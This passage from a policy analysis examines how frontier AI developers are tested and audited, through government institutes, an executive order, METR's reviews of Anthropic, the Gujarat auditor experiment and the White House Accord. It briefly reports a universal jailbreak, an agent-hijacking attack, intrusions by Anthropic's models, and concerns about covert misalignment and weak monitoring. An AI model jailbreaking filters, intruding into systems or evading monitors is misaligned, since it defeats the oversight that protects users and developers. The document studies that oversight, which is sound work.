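The best evidence on whether these tests have changed any product before release is from September 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI each described their work with the two institutes. Anthropic had let the institutes attack early versions of the filters that guard Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 against misuse. They found a universal jailbreak, one that works on many different requests, which disguised harmful exchanges so that the filters missed them. Anthropic said this led it to restructure the filters instead of fixing a single vulnerability.

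In OpenAI's main example, CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an already released product that carries out tasks for users. An attacker who combined these flaws with a trick for hijacking the agent could take over a session about half the time. OpenAI said it fixed the flaws within one business day. AISI had separately sent the company more than a dozen reports on weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse, and some of the reports led to engineering changes.

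These accounts come from the companies, which had reason to present the partnership as productive, but they are specific enough to be credible. Each concerns a defect that the developer also wanted to fix. A jailbreak embarrasses the company, and engineers can usually repair it in days or weeks. Public cases in which either institute measured a dangerous capability and the developer delayed a release because of it are much harder to find. This is roughly what the testing game predicts, since a company benefits from repairing a defect but gives its rivals an advantage if it delays a release.

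### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gives American testing by consent a more formal procedure. An unsigned earlier draft asked developers for 90 days with each model, and the final version cut this to 30, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. The full text, in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), sets out the following steps:

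1. Federal agencies develop a classified benchmark of AI models' advanced cyber capabilities, and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models meet the threshold, after consulting other officials.
3. A developer can ask the government whether a model still in development would qualify.
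4. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners".
5. The developer and the government together choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The 30-day period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public release. Many news reports don't clearly distinguish the two releases. Because the terms say "up to" 30 days, a developer could offer a week and still comply.

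The order then specifies that none of this authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It gives the agencies none of the four powers over developers. If the NSA concluded that a model could break into power stations, the developer could still release it on schedule, because the order attaches no consequence to the finding.

Breaking Defense (2026), a defence news site, argues that developers cannot opt out of the NSA's oversight, since the order tells the agency to run its benchmark whether or not they cooperate. Developers can still delay testing, however, because the order does not let the NSA demand an unreleased model. If a developer refuses to share one, the agency would have to wait for the release and test the public version, unless some other law gave it access.

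Keeping the benchmark's questions classified makes sense, partly because an enemy could learn from them which attacks worry the government. It is harder to justify hiding the threshold from developers, who then cannot work out for themselves whether the process applies to them. The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that helps someone make a pathogen but is mediocre at hacking would fall outside the order. CAISI could still test such a model under its own agreements.

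The Congressional Research Service sees possible gaps if large developers decline to take part, the criteria are narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks. It also warns that collecting sensitive details of models in federal systems could attract spies. It notes that the administration had separately required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Given that requirement, developers might reasonably question how voluntary the government's requests are.

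### The unpublished framework

The agencies had until 1 August to turn the order into a working framework. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that on 3 August a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the contents. White House staff went through the document with companies the next day. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among them. Semafor pointed out that companies that were not briefed would have to decide whether to join a scheme they had not read.

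The public knows about the framework from people who attended. Mills reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either term. The government would keep each model in a high-security environment, limit which employees could use it and log their access. Officials from several agencies would take part in the review. They encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form, which makes the results more relevant but leaves less time to make changes.

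Excluding open models is the weakest part of the design. Testing before release matters most for open models, because a developer cannot withdraw published weights if a later test goes badly, as it could with a closed model. The framework also states that nothing in it should restrict open models after release. One defence of the exclusion is that outsiders can examine open models more thoroughly than closed ones, but they can do so only after release.

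Nobody outside the process can say how many developers have used it. Neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or even disclose that a review took place, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in September that the company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". His statement confirms that one developer took part, but not what the reviewers found or whether OpenAI changed Astra as a result. A company whose review had gone badly would not have had to disclose it.

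### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has no legal authority, but in 2026 it published far more about what it found inside a developer than either government institute did. Its reviews of Anthropic illustrate what an invited outsider can establish.

Anthropic publishes reports arguing that the risk from its models is low. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) includes eight claims about misalignment, which here means models pursuing aims their developer did not intend. One is that the models probably lack strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do serious harm without anyone noticing. Another is that Anthropic is very unlikely to have missed severe, pervasive misalignment. A third is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from some other kinds of misalignment.

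Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and that the risk as of July 2026 was low. But they agreed mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because they trusted the safeguards or the alignment training. Of these reasons, limited capability is likely to stop holding first, since each new model is more capable than the last.

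The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. This makes a finding of low risk much less reassuring, and readers have to rely instead on knowing that the model could do little harm even if it were misaligned.

Anthropic had given METR its internal version of the report, which contained examples that the public version left out. These examples led the reviewers to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Without METR, people who read only the public version would not have known that their view of the monitoring was too favourable.

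Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it solely on the internal report. They could judge whether Anthropic's conclusions followed from its evidence, but not whether the evidence was complete, which Anthropic itself did not always know. After disclosing three intrusions by its models in July, Anthropic found a fourth in August while assembling records to share with METR, because its original search had missed those records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company then widened the search from about 141,000 transcripts to 481 million and found nothing else as serious. Preparing for an outside reviewer had exposed a gap that a reviewer working only from the July account would probably have missed.

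METR got much deeper access for its next project, on how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic staff gave interviews, and the company shared sensitive data, including results for unreleased models. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (5 November 2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. This disagreement is more pointed than the one in October because it concerns a threshold that Anthropic set for itself.

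The public can check less of that work. Anthropic made no redactions to the October review, although it had the right to redact any of it or veto it entirely. But it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the November review. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions, and it listed the kinds of important evidence it could and could not discuss. In a post quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check.

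Anthropic's reason is plausible, since a detailed account of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to its rivals. But the secrecy means that readers have to rely most on METR's judgement where METR learned the most. A public body with the power to demand information would face the same problem, because it too would have to keep trade secrets confidential, but it could decide what counted as a trade secret instead of leaving that to the company.

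Capacity is a further limit that legal powers would not fix either. When Anthropic announced in October that it would give METR researchers employee-level access, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Krell, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, expects the researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

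### Do evaluators who depend on goodwill soften their findings?

An evaluator that needs a developer's permission for its next test has a reason not to offend the developer in its current one. METR's record with Anthropic is some evidence against this worry. In March 2026, METR judged in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the company had generally presented its evidence clearly. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's earlier report on automated research and concluded that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that autumn, for a project the two had begun earlier in the year. METR also seems able to work with several developers at once, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all took part in the pilot for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Working with several developers makes an evaluator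 less dependent on any one of them, so it can criticize one at less risk.

This record has an obvious bias, because a developer that expects a harsh review can decline to invite one, leaving no report that could be judged too lenient. Anthropic has also built much of its reputation on safety, so dropping a critic would damage it more than it would most developers.

Evaluators may also soften a report by agreeing to leave things out, which a check for timid language would miss. AISI's first results, published in May 2024, reported that all five models it had tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. The finding was blunt, but AISI identified the models only by colour, so customers could not avoid the worst one and no developer had to answer for it. The limits OpenAI set on the inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in similarly kept the company's safeguards out of the report.

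Defenders of testing by consent reply that a company under legal compulsion will hand over only what the law requires. For example, American law required Volkswagen's diesel cars to pass an emissions test, and they passed because the company had programmed them to recognise the test and cut their emissions while it lasted. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides. AI evaluators need a willing developer even more, because it can explain how to get the best performance out of a model, supply a version without safeguards and mention unusual results that the evaluators didn't think to ask about.

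But the rest of the Volkswagen case supports giving regulators legal powers. Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the discrepancy in 2014 by driving the cars on ordinary roads, without needing the company's consent. Volkswagen then gave regulators misleading explanations for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015, only after they threatened not to approve its 2016 diesel models, which would have blocked their sale. Outsiders cannot test an unreleased AI model without the developer's consent, so they would find it much harder to catch an equivalent deception.

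An evaluator with a legal power also doesn't have to use it every time, as the NTSB's cooperation with airlines shows. If AISI or CAISI had a similar right of access to models, they could keep their present arrangements with willing developers, and a harsh report would no longer put the next test at risk. The European Commission has had the power to evaluate general-purpose models since August 2026, so the first evidence on whether developers share less with an evaluator they cannot refuse may come from Europe.

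## Outside auditors hired by the companies they audit

An audit checks whether an organisation's stated controls work, against a criterion fixed beforehand. Suppose an AI developer's policy requires a monitor to read every action the developer's AI agents take inside the company, and staff to look at each alert within an hour. An auditor would pick a few hundred alerts and check the logs to see how quickly staff opened them. An evaluator would instead try to get a harmful action past the monitor and measure how often that worked. The developer could pass the audit with a monitor that misses most attacks if the policy didn't specify how many the monitor had to catch.

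Audits can cover things that evaluations miss. An evaluator measures one model at one time, and the company may change its safeguards a week later. An auditor can check whether the company followed its own rules over a year, including during training runs that no outsider saw. But most of the evidence is in the company's records, and the company usually hires the auditor.

An auditor's independence depends mainly on who selects the auditor, who pays, who sets the criteria, who sees the report and who can dismiss the auditor. A company that selects its auditor can look for a lenient one. If it also pays, an auditor who wants more work has a reason to be lenient. A company that sets the criteria can leave out whatever it does badly. If only the company's managers see the report, nobody else can react to a bad one. A company that can dismiss its auditor at any time can do so just before a bad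 report is due.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much it matters who chooses and pays the auditor comes from Gujarat, in western India. Since 1996 the state has required many of its more polluting plants to have an outside audit every year. Auditors visit each plant three times a year, measure pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and send a report to the plant and the state pollution regulator. The plant chooses and pays the auditor. In 2009 and 2010, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement, described in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

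The old system had strict safeguards on paper. Audit team members needed relevant science or engineering degrees, and the regulator recertified each team every two years. No firm could audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm for false reports. But plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while taking all the measurements at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000. Some auditors were probably making up readings. The regulator didn't believe the reports, so it gave them only a token review.

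All 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions entered the experiment. The researchers put about half of them, chosen at random, under a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough for a proper audit and a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
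4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the colleges'. The least accurate quarter of auditors got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also took readings at some plants under the old system. For particulates, the fine dust in chimney gas, the legal limit was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant as compliant.

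The new system reduced false reports of compliance by about 80%. Fifteen audit firms worked under both systems in the second year, and comparisons within the same firm gave similar results, so the improvement did not come simply from better auditors. Some cheating probably continued, since auditors in the new system still reported 39% of particulate readings just under the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

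About six months after the last audits, plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and it came mainly from the dirtiest plants, so the share of readings within the legal limits hardly rose. The average is also affected by a few extremely dirty plants in the old system. When Duflo and colleagues capped the highest 1% of readings, the reduction fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons to think those readings were genuine. The evidence that auditors became more honest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much pollution fell.

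### What an industry could copy without a regulator

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so they could not measure the effect of each one separately. They argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even with repeat measurements. Without repeat measurements, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor. Some separate evidence supports the accuracy bonus, because reported pollution jumped at plants in the new system when the bonus began, but the researchers did not randomise its timing.

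AI companies could adopt all four changes by agreement. They could pay into a common fund, let an outside body assign auditors from an approved list, and hire a second firm to repeat part of each audit. But because there are only a handful of frontier developers, an auditor would soon audit the same companies again and might still want to please them.

Antitrust law could also be an obstacle. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, warns that even setting joint safety standards may raise antitrust concerns, and notes that plaintiffs have already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to slow development. An agreement among competitors on what to pay their auditors would probably attract more suspicion. A government could avoid the problem by running the fund itself.

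The Gujarat regulator also had powers that no industry body could copy. It could close a plant that submitted no audit, or cut off its water and electricity. Even so, roughly 30% of the plants in the study filed nothing in a given year, often claiming that the rule did not apply to them. The regulator could also punish pollution itself, and in the year before the study it had cut off utilities at about 10% of the plants that later filed audits. Duflo and colleagues expected plants to clean up only if an accurate report of high pollution would cost them more than cleaning up. Their results fit this expectation, because the dirtiest plants, for which the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, made most of the pollution cuts.

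An industry agreement could probably make audits more honest, but a company's response to an unfavorable report depends on the consequences it expects. Customers or insurers could penalize the company if the report is public, whereas there may be no penalty if only the board sees it.

In the United States, companies select and pay their financial auditors, but outside bodies write the accounting standards, and listed companies must publish the auditor's opinion. As Duflo and colleagues describe, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also placed these auditors under a non-profit corporation that decides who may audit, investigates auditors and sets fines. Three former heads of the US securities regulator also wanted to require companies to change auditors periodically, but that proposal failed.

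### The four layers of the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, of 29 September 2026, is the most prominent promise of outside audits in AI. Its text, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length, has four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking into systems.
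2. An internal team makes sure that these controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
3. An "independent external auditor or evaluator" assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

Infosecurity Magazine lists the signatories as Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos attended the White House meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

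The third layer is an audit in the sense used here, because the outsider checks whether controls are "operating as intended". But the company decides what is intended. If it intends its monitor to sample one agent action in a thousand, a monitor that does so passes the audit. The Accord names no auditor and sets no common criterion. It also allows an "auditor or evaluator", so the outsider could do either kind of work.

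| | Gujarat, old system | Gujarat, new system | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects the auditor | The plant | Researchers, at random | The company |
| Who pays | The plant | A central fund, at a flat rate | The company |
| Who sets the criterion | The state, through legal limits | The state, through legal limits | The companies |
| Who receives the report | The plant and the regulator | The plant and the regulator | A committee of the company's board |
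| Who can dismiss the auditor | The plant, by hiring another; the regulator, for false reports | The regulator, but not the plant | Not specified, so presumably the company |
| Who repeats part of the work | Nobody | Engineering colleges | Nobody |

Gujarat's old system failed even though auditors measured against legal limits and reported to a regulator with strong powers. The Accord has neither advantage. But its signatories are a few famous companies that can easily afford a proper audit and have a lot to lose if a false report comes to light, so their auditors may not cheat as often.

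### The deadlines of 3 December 2026

The Accord originally had no dates. On 3 December 2026 the White House published some after a meeting between the six companies and its AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

| What each company should have | By |
|---|---|
| An in-house team that watches over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
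| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for its technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Minimum standards that the controls must meet | 31 January 2027 |
| A meeting of independent directors on whether it has kept the Accord (an aim only) | 31 January 2027 |

*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in the Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House statement that the companies agreed to "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". The Accord asks the auditor to check whether the company's controls work, which is a different job from monitoring a model's safety. A company could choose whichever job it prefers and claim to have kept its word. The statement is also softer on the board committee, which each company only "will aim to" convene by the end of January.

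The order of the deadlines is also odd. The companies must hire their auditors a month before they must settle the minimum standards, and by the end of 2026 they need only a plan for the technical controls. An auditor who starts on 1 January may therefore find little to check. Starting early could still be useful, because an experienced auditor can point out that a draft standard is too vague to test. But an auditor who helps write the standard or design the controls will later be judging their own work.

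Stan points out that no deadline requires an auditor to finish anything. A company could therefore meet the deadline by signing a contract on 31 December and receive its first report in 2028.

According to TNOnline's *EUA*, a Brazilian report on the same statement, the companies agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, and stressed the need for standards for auditing internal controls. A shared standard would make audits comparable across companies, but it would not be independent, because the audited companies would also be writing it.

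### What the critics want

In the Fortune article *Schellman CEO*, Desai (2026) calls the lack of rules for auditors a critical gap. The Accord does not define who is qualified to do the assessments, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could fulfil the same promise with assessments of very different rigour. Desai gives the example of an evaluator that agrees to a narrow scope and then issues a favourable report. Customers may take the report as an endorsement of the whole system, even if the main risks were outside the scope.

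The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance. Stricter requirements for auditors would probably bring the firm business and could shut out research groups without accreditation. Still, the main criticism is correct, and anyone can check it against the Accord's text. Desai also accepts that assurance firms lack some of the necessary skills, because technical evaluators know more about how models behave and how attackers use them.

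The proposed remedies look weaker than the diagnosis. Desai wants minimum qualifications, transparent methods, disclosure of commercial relationships and independent review of auditors' work. Gujarat already had qualifications, certification, compulsory rotation and the threat of being struck off, and its auditors still reported most of the dirty plants as clean. Independent review is the most promising proposal, if the reviewer repeats part of the audit, as the engineering colleges did, and doesn't just read the auditor's paperwork.

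Other critics doubt that audits can reduce the harms of AI. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can do so. The Gujarat results partly support this, since honest reports seem to have mattered because of the penalties. But the regulator there could already close factories, and for years it had too little reliable information to use the audits. Giving an AI regulator similar powers would not by itself settle who checks the companies' claims.

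Duball reports that President Trump defended self-policing by saying that models are very complex and that it is "very hard" to have somebody come in and examine them. If he is right, the auditors the companies have promised to hire will face the same difficulty. Zuckerberg defended the Accord more modestly, as a start and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

### What the signatories would have to publish

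The Accord names only the board committee as a recipient of the auditor's reports. Outsiders could check most of the deadlines if each company published a page or two by early February 2027 listing its auditor, the contract date, the head of the internal team, the full minimum standards, and the board committee's members and meeting date. Companies could do this without revealing anything sensitive, and a company that refused would give readers reason to suspect it had missed a deadline.

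To tell whether the controls work, outsiders would need more:

- the exact standard the auditor used, and proof that the company fixed it before the period under audit
- which models, teams and months the audit covered, what it left out, and any records the company refused to provide
- how many items the auditor tested and how many failed
- the auditor's conclusion in the auditor's own words
- what the company did about each failure, and by when
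- any other business between the company and the auditor, including help with designing the controls
- if the auditor leaves early, an explanation from each side

Some details should remain secret, such as which kinds of attack a monitor fails to catch. But a company could safely disclose, for example, that staff opened 372 of 400 sampled alerts within the required hour. If the company does remove something, the auditor could at least describe what kind of evidence is missing, as METR did after Anthropic's redactions.

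The number of failures is probably the most useful item on the list, because it is hard to make a bad number sound good. It is also the item a company would most like to leave out. An auditor who depends on the company for next year's contract will find it hard to insist on including it, so both sides should agree to the right to publish in the contract, before either knows the result.

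## Voluntary rules with law behind them

Several of the voluntary schemes that worked were backed by legal powers. INPO could push out the managers of Peach Bottom partly because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had already shut the plant. Banks react to FATF's lists because their own regulators can fine them. In Gujarat, the dirtiest plants cut their pollution after honest audits because the state could cut off their electricity. These schemes seem to have succeeded more because of those powers than because of soft law, so copying only the voluntary part for AI would probably produce weaker results.

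That suspicion applies mainly to rules that cost a company more than they return to it. Internet protocols, for example, spread without any threat.

### The enforcement pyramid

*Responsive Regulation* (1992), by the law professor Ian Ayres and the criminologist John Braithwaite, is the standard account of law held in reserve. In their model, a regulator first tries to persuade a company to comply. If the company doesn't respond, the regulator escalates to a warning letter, then a civil penalty, a criminal penalty, suspension of the company's licence and finally revocation. Ayres and Braithwaite draw these steps as a pyramid because most cases should end at the wide base, with persuasion.

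They argue that persuasion works better when the regulator can escalate to harsher sanctions. A company that expects to lose its licence if it keeps resisting has a reason to settle early, so having a severe sanction available can lead to less punishment overall. The regulator should also ease off when the company improves, much as a player in a repeated game rewards a rival that starts cooperating again.

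The sanctions in the middle of the pyramid matter as much as those at the top. A regulator whose only sanction is to close the factory will rarely use it over a missing form, and the company knows this. Robert Baldwin and Julia Black, two British scholars of regulation, pointed out in 2008 that escalating step by step can also be the wrong approach to a potentially catastrophic risk, because the catastrophe may happen before the regulator reaches the stronger sanctions.

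Ayres and Braithwaite also proposed "enforced self-regulation", in which each company writes its own rules, a public agency approves them or sends them back, and the state can punish the company for breaking them. California has since adopted something similar for AI, but without requiring an agency to approve the rules.

### Heading off a law

Companies may also regulate themselves before any regulator exists, to make a law less likely. Adrienne Héritier and Sandra Eckert (2008) studied voluntary environmental agreements in the European plastics and paper industries. They found that the threat of legislation and pressure from campaign groups did much to persuade companies to make these agreements. For instance, PVC makers promised to recycle more of the plastic while the European Commission was considering legislation.

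The threat of legislation works best when a law is likely but avoidable. Suppose a binding rule would cost an industry 100, and parliament has a 60% chance of passing it if the industry does nothing but only a 20% chance if the industry has a credible scheme of its own. The scheme reduces the expected cost of legislation from 60 to 20, so it is worth having if it costs less than 40. If parliament is deadlocked and the chance of a law is only 5%, a scheme can save the industry at most 5. If the law is certain either way, the scheme saves nothing, although it may influence what the law requires. Even when a scheme is worthwhile for the industry, each company would prefer that the others pay for it.

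The White House Accord of September 2026 fits this pattern reasonably well. *Incumbent Advantage*, a hostile commentary from AI Central, quotes the accord as saying that its measures "may make sense to codify into laws and regulations" over time. AI Central thinks the six signatories want to write the future rules around controls they already have, at the expense of smaller competitors. The companies could also have signed because they feared stricter rules. The prospect of a law helps explain why they signed in both cases, but fear of stricter rules would give them more reason to make real changes.

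### Self-policing under scrutiny

Jodi Short and Michael Toffel studied the US Environmental Protection Agency's (EPA) Audit Policy to test how much a regulator's attention matters after a company has promised to police itself. Under this policy, if a company finds its own violation, reports it within 21 days and corrects it, the EPA can reduce the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was. The EPA waives all of that part if the company found the violation through systematic auditing, and 75% if it did not.

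Their first study, *Coerced Confessions* (2008), found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if the EPA had recently inspected them or taken other enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. Facilities that disclosed voluntarily were apparently responding to the regulator as well as to conscience.

The second study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), examined whether facilities that committed to police themselves then complied better, using data on US industrial facilities covered by the Clean Air Act from 1993 to 2003. Facilities were more likely to follow through when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, but also when they had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Those with a poor compliance record were significantly less likely to follow through.

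So steady inspection seems to be the useful kind of pressure, while a pointed threat may produce a promise that the company does little to keep. Another explanation is that companies that join only under threat were already less willing to change. The researchers could not fully rule this out, because facilities chose for themselves whether to join. The result on poor compliers weakens the case for trying to reform a careless AI developer by getting it to sign a voluntary commitment. The EPA's inspectors also had legal limits to check against, and no such limits exist for most of the risks in developers' safety frameworks.

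### Why companies treat guidance as binding

American agencies publish a lot of guidance that they call non-binding, but companies often follow it as if it were law. Nicholas Parrillo, a law professor at Yale, interviewed 135 people in agencies, companies and campaign groups to find out why. He published the results in 2019 as *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind*.

Parrillo found that the pressure to follow agency guidance comes mostly from the legal structure around it, often without any official intending to coerce. A company that needs an agency's approval before it can sell a product has a strong reason to do what the agency suggests. A drug maker, for example, could design a clinical trial differently, but arguing about it might delay the drug by months. A company that deals with the same inspectors every year wants their goodwill because it will eventually need their leniency.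 Some companies cannot risk even an accusation, because the process would hurt them even if they won. Compliance staff may also favour following the guidance for professional reasons.

The interviews show how the pressure works but not how common it is, because Parrillo did not draw a random sample. NIST's guidance on AI has the same legal form as the guidance he studied, but NIST neither licenses nor inspects American developers, so two of the main reasons for obeying are missing. In Europe, the AI Office will deal with the same few developers year after year, so its advice may carry more weight than its legal form suggests.

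### Deception law and public promises

A company that breaks a published promise may be liable under laws against deceiving consumers, even if no law required the promise. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforced privacy policies this way for decades, although most American companies had no general duty to publish one. The agency usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement, so it seeks an order, and breaking that order can be very expensive. Facebook paid $5 billion in 2019 to settle claims that it had violated a 2012 order.

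The FTC is now looking at AI safety promises. On 14 October 2026 it sent Anthropic and OpenAI civil investigative demands, a form of subpoena, each more than 50 pages long. *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency asked for documents on security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials, which would allow it to compare what the companies told the public with what they did. The agency also plans to make senior executives testify. *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) reports that when the agency confirmed the investigation two weeks earlier, it did not say whether it had found any violation.

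Eight states have gone further and sued OpenAI on the same day in October, alleging that it misled consumers about ChatGPT's safety, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* Most of the complaints concern children and vulnerable users, but they also cite the cybersecurity incidents. Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause on OpenAI's testing of advanced models, according to Stan's *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety* (2026). A court that granted the pause would be using a consumer protection law to control AI development, which is a very broad use of such a law.

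California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state alleges unfair or fraudulent business practices and a public nuisance, and claims the Hugging Face break-in was "entirely foreseeable" given how OpenAI tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). OpenAI has called the attack a warning shot and promised stronger safeguards. It told reporters in October that no system is perfect.

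Deception law covers only what a company has chosen to say. If a developer promises that outsiders will test every model and then releases one untested, a prosecutor can bring a case. If it promises only to "work towards" outside testing, it's hard to prove that it lied. A developer that says nothing faces even less legal risk, unless its silence makes something else it said misleading. Because the law punishes false promises rather than danger, a company that openly announces low standards has little to fear from it.

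Investigations can discourage developers from cooperating with voluntary oversight. AI Central reports that the FTC also plans to demand documents from METR, which examined several of the incidents. If prosecutors can obtain an invited evaluator's notes, a developer's lawyers may advise it to invite fewer evaluators or show them less.

### Government contracts

A government can make a voluntary standard a condition of its contracts. A supplier that breaks the condition may lose the contract, and one that falsely certifies to the US government that it meets the standard can owe three times the government's loss under the False Claims Act. This needs no new statute, but it binds only companies that want the government's business.

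Governments can also use procurement against a voluntary safety rule, as the main AI case so far shows. In contract talks with the Pentagon, Anthropic asked to exclude two uses of Claude, fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. In February 2026 President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and that no military contractor could do any business with it.

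According to *US Federal Government And Anthropic*, a brief for Congress by Harris and Cho, the Pentagon made the designation under two separate statutes, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California permanently blocked one designation and the order to contractors, ruling that they violated the company's constitutional rights and administrative law. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other, so the Pentagon can still remove Anthropic's products from its own systems.

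Anthropic's direct loss was small. The Pentagon contract was worth up to $200 million in total, less than half a percent of the $47 billion in annual revenue the company was on course for in May. Claude became the most popular free app on Apple's US store the day after the announcement. The order to contractors was the more serious threat because it would have extended the government's leverage to Anthropic's other customers, and some contractors did stop using Claude. A rule that depends on procurement is therefore secure only while the buyer wants it, and here the buyer wanted fewer restrictions.

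### Negligence

Someone who suffers harm can sue a company for failing to take reasonable care. Courts often look at industry standards to decide what was reasonable, so a voluntary standard can affect a verdict even if the company never adopted it.

A company can follow the standard and still lose a lawsuit. In the American case *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their coal barges in a storm. Neither had a working radio, which would have given the crews a forecast in time to find shelter. Few tug owners supplied radios then, but the court still held the owners responsible, because an entire industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution. The same reasoning could be used against companies that write a weak common standard and then cite their compliance as a defense.

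Families have sued OpenAI for wrongful death, alleging that ChatGPT contributed to their relatives' deaths. Plaintiffs in such cases might cite NIST's guidance, a rival's stricter safeguards or OpenAI's own published policies as evidence of what a careful company would have done. American courts often let juries see a company's internal rules, but they generally don't treat a breach of those rules as negligence in itself, partly because that would punish companies for setting stricter rules than the law requires.

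Negligence law is slow and mostly compensates victims after the harm. It protects poorly against a disaster whose costs would exceed what the developer could pay. It also requires proof of who caused the harm, which may be hard to establish if an attacker used several models.

Legislatures can explicitly tie liability to a voluntary standard, which gives companies a legal reason to follow it. Texas's AI law, in force since January 2026, protects a company from liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with NIST's voluntary framework for generative AI or another recognised one.

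### California's SB 53

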